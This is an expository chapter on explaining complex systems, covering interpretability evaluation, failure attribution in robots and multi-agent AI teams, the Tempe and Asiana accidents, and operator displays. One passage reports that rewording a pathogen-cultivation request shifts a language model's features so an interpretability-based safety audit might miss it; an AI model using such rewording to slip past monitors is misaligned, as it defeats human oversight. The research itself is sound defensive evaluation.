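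Other methods have similar problems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from random language models can get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from trained ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that some sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A feature with a clear label may therefore have nothing to do with how the network computes its answer.

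### Treating an explanation as an estimate

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong. In practice, researchers would:

1. State which questions the explanation must answer, such as what the system outputs on ordinary inputs or after particular interventions.
2. State which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error.
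3. Report the error of the best explanation and how much it varies with the data and settings.
4. If several explanations fit equally well, report all of them.
5. Run the same analysis on alternative systems that lack the supposed mechanism.

If *m* of *B* alternative systems score at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is:

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as well, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If three of 100 do, *p* is 4/101, or 0.040.

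The alternative determines what the test can rule out. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while randomising one block of layers tests only that block. For the coffee robot, engineers could replace the detector messages given to the planner's model with messages from other runs chosen at random. If the chain's fidelity hardly changes, the detector contributes almost nothing to the explanation's success.

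These checks take little compute, and some require running the network only once more. But doing better than a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. The false carry in Llama 3.1 8B might well pass it, since the model had to learn the directions that the mapping exploited. Researchers could also choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers would at least see which questions they chose.

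### Searching for counterexamples

A random sample may miss the inputs on which an explanation fails, so engineers can search for them. In a simulator, a program could vary the lighting, the battery level and a person's position, keep the changes that bring the chain's prediction closer to a mismatch with the robot's action, and continue until it finds one. Engineers can use each counterexample to find where the chain needs correcting.

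Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how easily rewording an input changes the explanation of a language model. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that topic. After a minor rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them might have let a dangerous request through.

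The table gives the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after each change, averaged over the layers. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0.33 means they share half their features.

| Model and substitute | One word replaced with a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
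| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

A low overlap doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the language model's computation may have changed. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word changed the model's most likely next token 21% of the time. A counterexample has to show that the explanation and the model disagree.

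If a thorough search finds no counterexample, that is better evidence than a random sample of the same size, but it isn't a proof.

### Proving a limit on the error

A proof can cover every input in a specified set, including those nobody would think to test. The *compact proofs* method, described earlier, uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* applied the method to 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that these networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most.

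There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The explanation allows much shorter proofs, but they guarantee a lower accuracy. The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Divide the network into three paths and check each fully | 95.3% | 34 million |
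| Use more of the explanation to shorten the checks | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one technique for limiting the error | 34.9% | 2 million |

The 95.3% guarantee needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, but it still allows for errors on nearly 800,000 inputs. The proof also concerns how often the network is right, so it doesn't explain the network's mistakes.

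Proofs for language models are much less advanced. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically from a *crosscoder*, a set of features shared by several layers. The proof bounds the error layer by layer, like the earlier bound for continuous signals. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bound was meaningful within a single MLP layer but too weak to guarantee anything for the whole model.

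Much of the error each layer adds arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron. Keeping only each neuron's dominant feature preserved about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This should make shorter proofs possible, although stronger versions of the training made the crosscoder less accurate.

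Ladner and Althoff instead calculated how far a substitute can differ from the layer it describes. They defined a range of internal values around each sentence, based on the effect of replacing its words with synonyms, and used a verification program to prove an upper limit on the difference across that range. For GPT-2, the differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one layer's sparse autoencoder to reduce the proven limit lowered it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

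Extending this to the whole network would require showing that every possible output of one layer lies within the range verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified range was about five times too small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses similar verification programs to find circuits in vision models that provably keep matching the network under small changes to the input.

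Complete proofs are already practical for simple designed components. If the coffee robot's planner has six states and five yes-or-no inputs, engineers can compare the planner's software with its model on all 192 combinations. If the planner has no other inputs or memory, this proves that the model is exact. The person detector takes in camera images, and there are far too many possible images to check this way.

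## Tracing one action to the component that caused it

A person who asks why the coffee never came doesn't need an explanation of the whole robot. They need to know which part made the difference this time, and what would have changed the result. With component models and a record of the signals between components, an engineer can find out as follows:

1. Collect the record for the period of the request, including the messages between components, each component's state and any errors.
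2. Find the candidates by working backwards from the action. The robot stayed still, so the engineer starts with the navigation module and then looks at the planner, which gave it its orders.
3. Use each candidate's model to explain its output from its recorded input.
4. Put these explanations in the order in which the components acted.
5. Check for contradictions. If the planner ordered a drive to the kitchen, the navigation module's record should show that the order arrived.
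6. Remove the suspected cause and run the chain again. If the coffee still doesn't come with the charger unplugged, there is a second cause.

An engineer with a diagram of the robot can easily find the candidate components, but the robot's owner doesn't know what its components are. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* proposes an architecture that hides the components from the user. Each component has its own recorder and its own explainer, a program that answers questions about that component. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes each one to the right explainer.

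To find the right explainer, the interface can send the question to all of them, and those whose components weren't involved return no answer. If each kind of action comes from only one component, a fixed index of actions and their components is enough. Otherwise, the system can tag every action with the component that caused it. Tags don't help with a question such as "why didn't you go to the kitchen?", because there is no action to tag. To answer it, the recorders must have stored the alternatives, or the explainer must rerun the component to find out what would have led to the other action.

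Answers also need links to other components, so that the user can ask follow-up questions. Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The first explanation is that the car couldn't stop because another car was close behind, and that no other manoeuvre was possible. An investigator asks why no other manoeuvre was possible and eventually learns that the image module had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a person.

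Several components could contribute to such a decision. For example, the sensing component might rule out stopping, a rule-based component might rule out changing lanes, and a planner might then choose to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option. A tag on the final action would name the planner, even if the planner made the best choice its information allowed. Winikoff's paper, which describes a design rather than a working system, leaves open what the interface should do when no single component is responsible.

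### Asking one explainer or all of them

Love and colleagues built a similar working system, HEXAR, on a TIAGo home robot. HEXAR could in principle use several explainers per question, but the version they tested chose one. The robot had five modules, and each explainer used a different technique.

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
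| Navigation | A language model reads filtered logs, guided by examples of typical problems |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | A template reports that an utterance took too long |
| Pizza recommendation | LIME finds the ingredient that most influenced the choice |

To choose an explainer, HEXAR first checks the robot's latest plan. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, it uses the explainer for the relevant module. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the wording of the question.

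Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One queried all five explainers and had a language model merge the answers. The other gave a single language model all the logs and values that HEXAR used. The team recorded 60 runs, using three versions of the task for each of 20 scenarios. They asked three questions about every run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, so each method had to produce 180 explanations.

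| | HEXAR, one explainer | All explainers, merged | One model reading all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Root cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 10.1 s | 7.9 s |

Most of the improvement in finding the root cause seems to come from the specialised explainers, since the merged answers used the same explainers and included the root cause almost as often as HEXAR did. Choosing a single explainer mainly reduced the false statements. The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation, planning and the simple skills, but much worse on asking a person for help, a complicated skill for which HEXAR had a causal model.

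The charger scenario shows how merging adds errors. HEXAR correctly answered that the robot couldn't navigate because it was charging. The merged answer mentioned the charger too, but falsely added that the plan was wrong because it sent the robot to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen. Many of the false statements in merged answers came from the planner's explainer, which reported problems in plans that had none. The wording of the question may have contributed, because "why didn't you bring it?" implies that something went wrong. The planner's explainer receives the status of each step, so it could detect that one had failed, but it doesn't receive the navigation logs. The model that merged the answers had instructions only to select the relevant information. Comparing each answer with the recorded plan could have caught the error.

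Merging would probably work even less well in a larger system. Suppose a machine has 20 components and only one is at fault. If the explainer for each of the other 19 independently reports a nonexistent problem 2% of the time, about 32% of merged answers will contain at least one nonexistent problem.

HEXAR picked the right explainer for 179 of the 180 questions. The exception was "Why didn't you go to the living room?", which asked about something the robot hadn't done. The robot was supposed to deliver a book, but its plan left out the trip to the living room. HEXAR consulted the navigation explainer, which didn't have enough information to answer. The navigation module had never received an order to go there, so the explanation was in the plan.

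These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than most real investigations. Love and colleagues caused the problems themselves by changing settings, placing obstacles and inserting faulty plans, and they wrote down one root cause for each scenario. In many scenarios a module reported its own failure, which made the right explainer easy to choose. The 180 explanations cover only 20 situations, so they are not independent.

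Three of the paper's co-authors judged the explanations. They didn't know which method had produced each one, and they disagreed on only about 1% of their judgements. Still, judgements from outsiders would be stronger evidence. All the language models in the test were copies of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes when reading all the logs.

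Love and colleagues also acknowledge that their explainers depended little on one another. Choosing one explainer works less well when a failure has two causes. Suppose the robot is on its charger and its plan also sends it to the wrong room. HEXAR would find that navigation had failed and give the charger as the cause. The owner would unplug the robot, and it would then drive to the wrong room.

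### The collision in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on what the car's systems did. The car was travelling at 43 mph under computer control, and its safety driver was not paying attention just before the impact.

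For each part of the system, it is possible to give an explanation that is correct but doesn't explain the collision.

| Part of the system | Correct explanation | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar (a laser scanner) | They registered the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact | Why the car didn't slow down |
| Classification | The software labelled the pedestrian an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle | Why an object with an uncertain label didn't make the car more cautious |
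| Path prediction | The expected path varied along with the labels | Why the car didn't respond to the uncertainty |
| Braking decision | The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard | Why the car didn't then do so |
| Emergency braking | Uber had disabled it under computer control to reduce erratic driving | How the car was supposed to avoid a collision |
| Warning system | Uber relied on the driver to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert the driver | Why Uber chose this combination |

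At 43 mph, a car covers about 115 metres in 6 seconds and 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. If hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 26 metres to stop. Braking hard with 1.3 seconds left would therefore have reduced the impact speed to about 10 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. Braking a few seconds earlier would have stopped the car well short of the pedestrian. The sequence of events suggests that the changing labels and predictions delayed the decision to brake, though the passage Gilpin quotes doesn't state this directly.

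The handover to the driver was a separate problem. It can be reasonable to disable emergency braking if a driver is ready to take over, or to omit an alert if the car brakes by itself. With both choices in place, the software could determine that a collision was coming and neither brake nor warn anyone. An engineer who examined only the braking module would miss this problem, because the module worked as designed.

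Gilpin calls failed communication among the subsystems the root cause. This fits the missing alert and perhaps the unstable labels. But Uber had deliberately disabled emergency braking, and better communication would not by itself have turned it back on. A later paper, *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023), distinguishes an explanation of one subsystem's behaviour from a system-wide explanation, which connects the subsystems' reasons in a mostly causal chain. For the Tempe collision, that chain would have to include Uber's design decisions as well as the car's signals.

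### Reconciling conflicting components

Gilpin's 2020 architecture tries to resolve conflicts between subsystems with explanations that the machine itself can use. The version for a self-driving car covers vision, lidar and "tactics", which means the brakes, steering and power. It works as follows:

1. Translate each subsystem's output into short symbolic statements, such as (object, moving, true). Labels from a camera and distances from a laser scanner are hard to compare until they are in the same language.
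2. Check each subsystem's statements against common-sense facts and rules. A separate monitor for each subsystem judges whether its output is reasonable and lists the reasons.
3. Compare the reasons. If they conflict, a program called the explanation synthesizer uses a list of priorities to decide which subsystem to trust.

Passenger safety comes first on the list, followed by the passengers' sense of safety, their comfort and the efficiency of the trip. Gilpin implemented only the first. Under this rule, passengers are safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and no threatening object is present. An object is a threat if it is large, moving and close.

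Gilpin tested the architecture on a simulation of the Tempe collision. The vision subsystem reported a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its monitor judged this unreasonable because the three had little in common except that they could be in the same place. The lidar monitor found a large moving object that the car should avoid. The tactics monitor found nothing wrong, because the car had been going fast and straight for the past ten seconds, and recommended continuing. The synthesizer classified the lidar's object as a threat, gave less weight to the vision system, and recommended slowing down and veering. Its explanation included the reasons for trusting the lidar.

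This shows that the architecture can represent the conflict and resolve it sensibly. It is weak evidence that the architecture would have prevented the collision, because Gilpin designed this version to detect and explain that accident. Gilpin also supplied the changing labels by hand and altered the lidar data, since the simulator couldn't show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle.

A second test used a version of nuScenes, a collection of real driving data, that contained 18,538 labelled objects. Gilpin corrupted half the objects in each frame by giving them a wrong label or a slightly wrong size, then measured how well the architecture detected the errors. The figures are averages over ten runs.

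| How the system settles conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| It always prefers one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| It uses the passenger-safety rule | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety rule reduced both kinds of mistake. But each inserted error affected the description of a single object, so the test didn't cover causes that lie between components. The test also measured whether the system detected an error, not whether its explanation was correct.

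The rules need more work. A car that treats every large moving object nearby as a threat might brake constantly, and Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving. The priorities also cover only the passengers and the trip, so a pedestrian matters only as an object that might endanger the car. A real car would need a rule that protects pedestrians even when hitting them would not harm anyone inside.

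### Finding the faulty step in a team of AI agents

Some software consists of several AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can use tools such as a web browser. One agent might plan the work, another search for information, and a third check the result. They exchange messages in ordinary language, and a developer who wants to know why the final answer was wrong may have to read a hundred of them. The coffee robot's navigation module can report that it failed to drive, but an agent that misreads a web page usually passes on the wrong fact without reporting an error.

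*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a failure. It contains transcripts of 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, marking the responsible agent and step. The best automatic method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

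The table shows more recent results. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Each cell gives the percentage of failures for which the method found the right agent and the right step.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
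| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The first two rows come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Its method, EMFA, works much as an engineer investigating the coffee robot would. It finds the step where the failure became visible, works out which messages used information from which earlier ones, and traces that information backwards. It then works forwards, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Finally, a language model judges whether correcting each of up to four candidate steps would have prevented the failure.

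The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The newer models in these rows did about as well as EMFA without its elaborate procedure. The comparison is rough because the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so one long transcript would change a result by 3.6 points. Stronger models have come out since.

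Smaller models may contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompting method found the faulty step in 14.3% of the short runs, while a probe trained on the model's internal activations found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but doesn't output it. However, the probe was trained on labelled failures, so some of the difference may come from it learning where the benchmark's errors tend to occur.

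Fuller records make it much easier to trace a failure to its cause. Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not the full inputs they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of its cases, developers can't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records. A model given the full record and the correct answer to the original task found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. When the method had the full record and could also rerun the agents to test possible causes, step accuracy rose to 33.3%. With reruns but without the correct answer, which a developer often doesn't have, it was 27.6%.

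Much higher scores come from easier tests. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) trained a small network to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal activations. The network found 91.4% of them on the Who&When Pro benchmark, after training on other examples from the same benchmark. On the original Who&When, it found 45.4% in short runs and 33.3% in long ones.

The Who&When Pro benchmark creates failures by inserting an error into a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier on the two agent systems in the benchmark that record their reasoning. The classifier looked at the reasoning in one step at a time and still picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. An inserted error can therefore be recognised from its wording, without tracing its effects. A developer looking for an error that occurred naturally won't have this clue.

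### More than one possible cause

The benchmarks also define the cause of a failure differently. In Who&When, the decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, allowing later steps to adapt. TraceElephant uses a different rule when a later agent is responsible for catching mistakes. Suppose a search agent reports a wrong date and a checking agent approves it. Who&When attributes the failure to the search agent, while TraceElephant attributes it to the checking agent, because the team could still have recovered until that agent missed the error.

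If the robot is on its charger and its plan sends it to the wrong room, correcting only one of these problems won't get the coffee delivered, so there is no decisive error under the Who&When definition. *DCFA* (2026) proposes choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. This always gives an answer, but the owner needs to know about both problems.

Experts also often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every such step in each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. One reason is that people have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. An expert who expects them to search the web first may call it a mistake to start by writing code, while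 another accepts either approach.

In and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated language models by accepting only one answer. They ask a model several times, rank the steps by how often it names each as the cause, and compare this ranking with the experts' votes. The best single model scored 0.44 on long runs, where 1 is a perfect match and random rankings scored 0.13. Combining models from different companies raised the score to about 0.5. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the low accuracy, but the models still miss much of what the experts find. A ranking is more useful to a developer than a single answer, because it shows what to check next if the top-ranked step was not the cause.

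In a case like Tempe, the choice of rule could change where the blame falls. If a stable label would have made the car brake in time, the earliest decisive error was in the classification software. Under TraceElephant's rule, the blame could fall on the driver, who was supposed to intervene and missed the last chance to do so. Neither answer includes the missing alert or the disabled emergency braking. An investigator who wants to prevent the next collision should test the effect of changing each of these four factors separately and report every change that would have helped.

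## Presenting explanations to operators

An *operator*, the person who supervises a system while it runs, may have only seconds to decide whether to take over, whereas investigators can spend months on a collision. Unlike an engineer, who wants to know which component failed and how to repair it, an operator needs to know what the system is doing, why, what it will do next, and when to step in.

Component models can supply most of the information an operator needs. A component's current state shows what it is doing, and the condition that led to that state shows why. Running the models forward predicts what comes next. To decide when to step in, the operator also needs to know how reliable the system is and how much time is left.

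### How much an operator can read

Adults read about 240 words a minute. If a machine has ten components and a program writes one 15-word sentence about each, the operator needs about 38 seconds to read them all. An aircraft that is 500 feet up and descending at 1,200 feet per minute reaches the ground in 25 seconds, and its pilots have to fly it during that time as well as read.

Explanations of neural networks take far longer to read. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the attribution graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, typically contains 600 to 5,000 features. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to read such a graph by hand. Each graph explains one token, so reading the graphs for a 100-token answer would take about 200 hours.

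A program can run the whole chain and show the operator a small part of it. The designer has to decide which part to show, and the operator has to understand what it implies.

### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing in San Francisco, and three passengers died. A captain who was new to the 777 was flying, and a second captain was instructing him. A third pilot observed. The aircraft's autopilot controlled its path, and its autothrottle could control its speed by adjusting engine thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the trainee switched off the speed control without realising it:

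1. The aircraft was too high, so the trainee selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the pilots have selected. As Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports from the investigators' account, the trainee had set 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that and began to climb.
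2. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed.
3. The cockpit display announced the change for 10 seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.
4. The pilots then switched off their two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at the same time. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), switching both off together would have made the autothrottle hold the approach speed of 137 knots.
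5. At about 500 feet, the aircraft slowed to 137 knots and kept slowing. The instructor didn't detect the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the trainee for at least 24.
6. The instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, and added thrust. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The trainee believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers, and that it would always prevent the speed from falling too low. It could activate automatically at low speed, but not in HOLD mode. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* quotes the NTSB investigator Roger Cox as saying that with this protection the autothrottle would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

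The display correctly showed HOLD, but the trainee lacked a correct model of what the autothrottle does in that mode. The NTSB refers to his "faulty mental model". FlightGlobal reports that the head of training at a large 777 operator told investigators he didn't think the behaviour was widely known. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that Boeing's manuals didn't mention that switching off both flight directors restores speed control. However, one of Asiana's ground instructors said he had warned a class that included the trainee about the exceptions to the wake-up feature, so hearing the rule in class evidently wasn't enough.

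Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* also cites the poorly managed descent, inadequate monitoring of the airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing, and lists fatigue and gaps in training as contributing factors. A clearer display might not have saved the flight, but if the crew had understood HOLD correctly, they would have had a reason to watch the airspeed.

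In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for better training on autothrottle modes, more intuitive controls, and alerts that account for the phase of flight. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later proposed requiring new software on many 777s, partly because it had found the fleet's low-speed protection insufficient.

### Displays of the current mode

A mode display shows the current state from a component model, but not the rules for what the component does in that state. This works well if the operator already knows the rules. "HOLD" was enough for a pilot who knew it meant that nothing was controlling the speed. A label such as "speed not controlled" would have shown the consequence directly, though the crew would still have had to look at it.

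In *The dynamics of belief*, Beggs and Tucker (2022) propose displaying how well the current mode suits the situation and which mode is likely to come next. A program uses the system's monitoring data to score how suitable each mode is, then shows the result as a point in a geometric shape with a mode at each corner.

Suppose the coffee robot has three modes, "deliver", "recharge" and "wait for help", with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The display is a triangle with a corner for each mode, and a point near the "deliver" corner shows the current scores. As the battery runs down, the point moves towards "recharge", and the robot changes mode when the point crosses a threshold. The owner can see the change coming and let the robot finish the delivery first, or plug it in.

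This display adds a prediction to the mode label, but still doesn't show the reasons. It also becomes hard to draw as the number of modes grows. Four modes need a tetrahedron, and with five or more, no shape in ordinary space has a separate position for every combination of scores. The proposal is theoretical and leaves open whether operators would read such a display correctly.

Beggs and Tucker want a display to show how the system actually works without concealing important properties. They also say that explanation is impossible without simplifying and hiding a great deal. A designer therefore needs a way to determine which details are safe to hide.

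### When two states can look the same

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal test for simplified displays in work that includes *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). A display fails the test if it shows two machine states as one when they need different responses from the operator or when the same event can lead them to different outcomes.

Suppose the coffee robot's drive has three states. The robot pauses when something blocks its path, and locks its wheels when something hits its bumper. The table shows what each event does.

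| State | Something blocks the path | The path clears | Something hits the bumper | Someone presses reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Paused | Driving | Locked | Driving |
| Paused | Paused | Driving | Locked | Paused |
| Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked | Driving |

The designer wants a single light that is green when the robot is driving and red when it is standing still. To check whether this is acceptable:

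1. Mark every pair of states that need different responses. People should keep clear of a moving robot, so this applies to driving and paused, and to driving and locked. Suppose people can treat the two stationary states alike for the moment.
2. For each unmarked pair, check where every event leads. If it leads to a marked pair, mark this pair too. When the path clears, a paused robot starts driving and a locked one stays locked. Driving and locked are already marked, so the designer must also mark paused and locked.
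3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The display can merge any pair that is still unmarked.

Every pair is marked here, so the red light is inadequate. An owner may assume that the wheels are locked, move a chair out of the way, and bend down in front of a robot that is about to start. An owner who instead assumes that the robot is paused may clear the path and wait, although a locked robot won't move until it is reset. The display needs separate messages, such as "paused, will restart when the path is clear" and "locked, press reset".

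The designer could change the robot instead. If a paused robot also waited for someone to press reset, the paused and locked states would lead to equivalent outcomes after every event, and the display could show one message for both, "stopped, press reset". The display would be simpler, but the owner would have to press a button every time a chair got in the way. If someone should also inspect the robot for damage after a collision, the two states would need different responses, and the display would again have to distinguish them.

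The test is useful because it defines precisely what counts as leaving out too much. A program can apply it to any machine with a complete diagram of states and events. But a system of ten components with four states each can have about a million combined states, which form some 550 billion pairs. Faster algorithms avoid comparing every pair, but designers will often have to simplify each component first.

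Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that an operator will notice or understand the display. Degani and Heymann therefore also compare the machine with the operator's own model of it, which comes largely from manuals and training. The 777 displayed HOLD and speed mode differently, but the Asiana trainee's model, in which HOLD led back to speed control, would have failed this comparison.

### The three levels of transparency

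*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts the information an operator might need into three levels. The levels draw partly on an earlier theory of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The examples here apply the levels to the coffee robot.

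| Level | What the operator learns | Example | Where a chain gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed actions | "Fetching coffee through the hallway" | Current states of the planner and navigation module |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "The dining room door is closed" | Conditions in the component models |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | "Coffee in 4 minutes, unless nobody is in the kitchen to help (1 chance in 5)" | The chain, run forward with its margins of error |

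The levels are separate kinds of information, so an operator doesn't always need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. The reasons, which take up most of this kind of explanation for an engineer, can then be left out first. The Asiana pilots needed a prediction that the speed would soon fall below 137 knots more urgently than an explanation of how the autothrottle got into HOLD.

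Level 3 is also the hardest to get right because errors accumulate when the chain uses its own outputs as inputs, so showing operators a prediction without its margin of error could be worse than showing them no prediction.

An operator who knows the system's reasons on one occasion still doesn't know how often it is right. Chen and colleagues therefore also discuss showing a system's purpose, process and past performance. An operator should know, for example, that an unmanned vehicle tends to be unreliable on certain terrain. This information comes from test records, which a component model won't contain unless engineers attach them.

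Each level also gives the operator more to read. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, and suggest reducing that workload by calculating predictions for the operator and combining information in graphics.

### Ecological displays

An *ecological display* uses visual features, such as the length, angle or colour of a line, to show the relationships that limit what the operator can safely do. Chen and colleagues give the example of a map on which the size and opacity of an icon represent the vehicle's capabilities and how soon it can reach a target. The operator can compare vehicles without reading numbers for each one.

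The 777 had a similar instrument, a green arc on its map that shows where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude if it continues as it is. If the arc lies beyond the point where the aircraft should be at that altitude, the aircraft is too high. Rosenkrans reports that Cox mentioned the arc among the cues the Asiana crew could have used.

A display could also show the last moment at which adding thrust will still work. Suppose the engines need 8 seconds to go from idle to full thrust. An aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute loses 160 feet in that time, and one descending at 700 feet per minute loses about 93. A line on the altitude scale could mark the lowest height from which the aircraft can recover, and rise as the descent gets faster. The real calculation would also depend on airspeed. The NTSB suggested a similar alert based on airspeed, altitude and engine response time.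 The aircraft already had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight.

Ecological displays use equations and limits from the component models, but they do not show why the automation acted and may not even show its mode. Operators who are wrong about the mode can therefore still see the aircraft approaching a limit. The omission is a problem when the right response depends on the cause, such as whether the autothrottle has stopped controlling speed or an engine has failed.

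A line that marks a safety limit is accurate only if the equation used to calculate it is accurate. If the model of the engines is too optimistic, an operator who relies on the line may wait too long to act, so the designer should add the model's margin of error to the limit. Even a correct line helps only an operator who looks at it, and the Asiana pilots paid little attention to the airspeed because they believed it was under control. Designers can add a warning sound, which operators can hear wherever they are looking.

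### Answering questions

A question-and-answer system shows operators the part of the chain they ask about. HEXAR, for example, gave the coffee robot's users short text answers. This approach suits people who want to understand one surprising action and have time to ask.

*Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things* (Newsome, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) draws on 73 cases of people explaining things to one another. People followed a different process when explaining why a device did something surprising than when explaining how it works in general. In both, a good explainer considers what the other person already knows and finds out whether the explanation satisfied them. A program that prints one answer does neither, although it can take follow-up questions.

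Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025), in *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*, built a prototype that presents a system as a row of connected blocks. Their example predicts heart disease. One block rejects unsuitable inputs, three different models each make a prediction, another block combines the predictions, and a final one can override a harmful result. The user can open a block and ask three kinds of question:

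- For "why?" and "why not?", the prototype uses LIME and SHAP to show which inputs mattered most.
- For "what if?", the user changes an input, such as the patient's blood pressure, and the prototype runs the model again.

The "what if?" answers are more dependable because they come from the model itself. A language model can also query the same blocks and answer in ordinary language.

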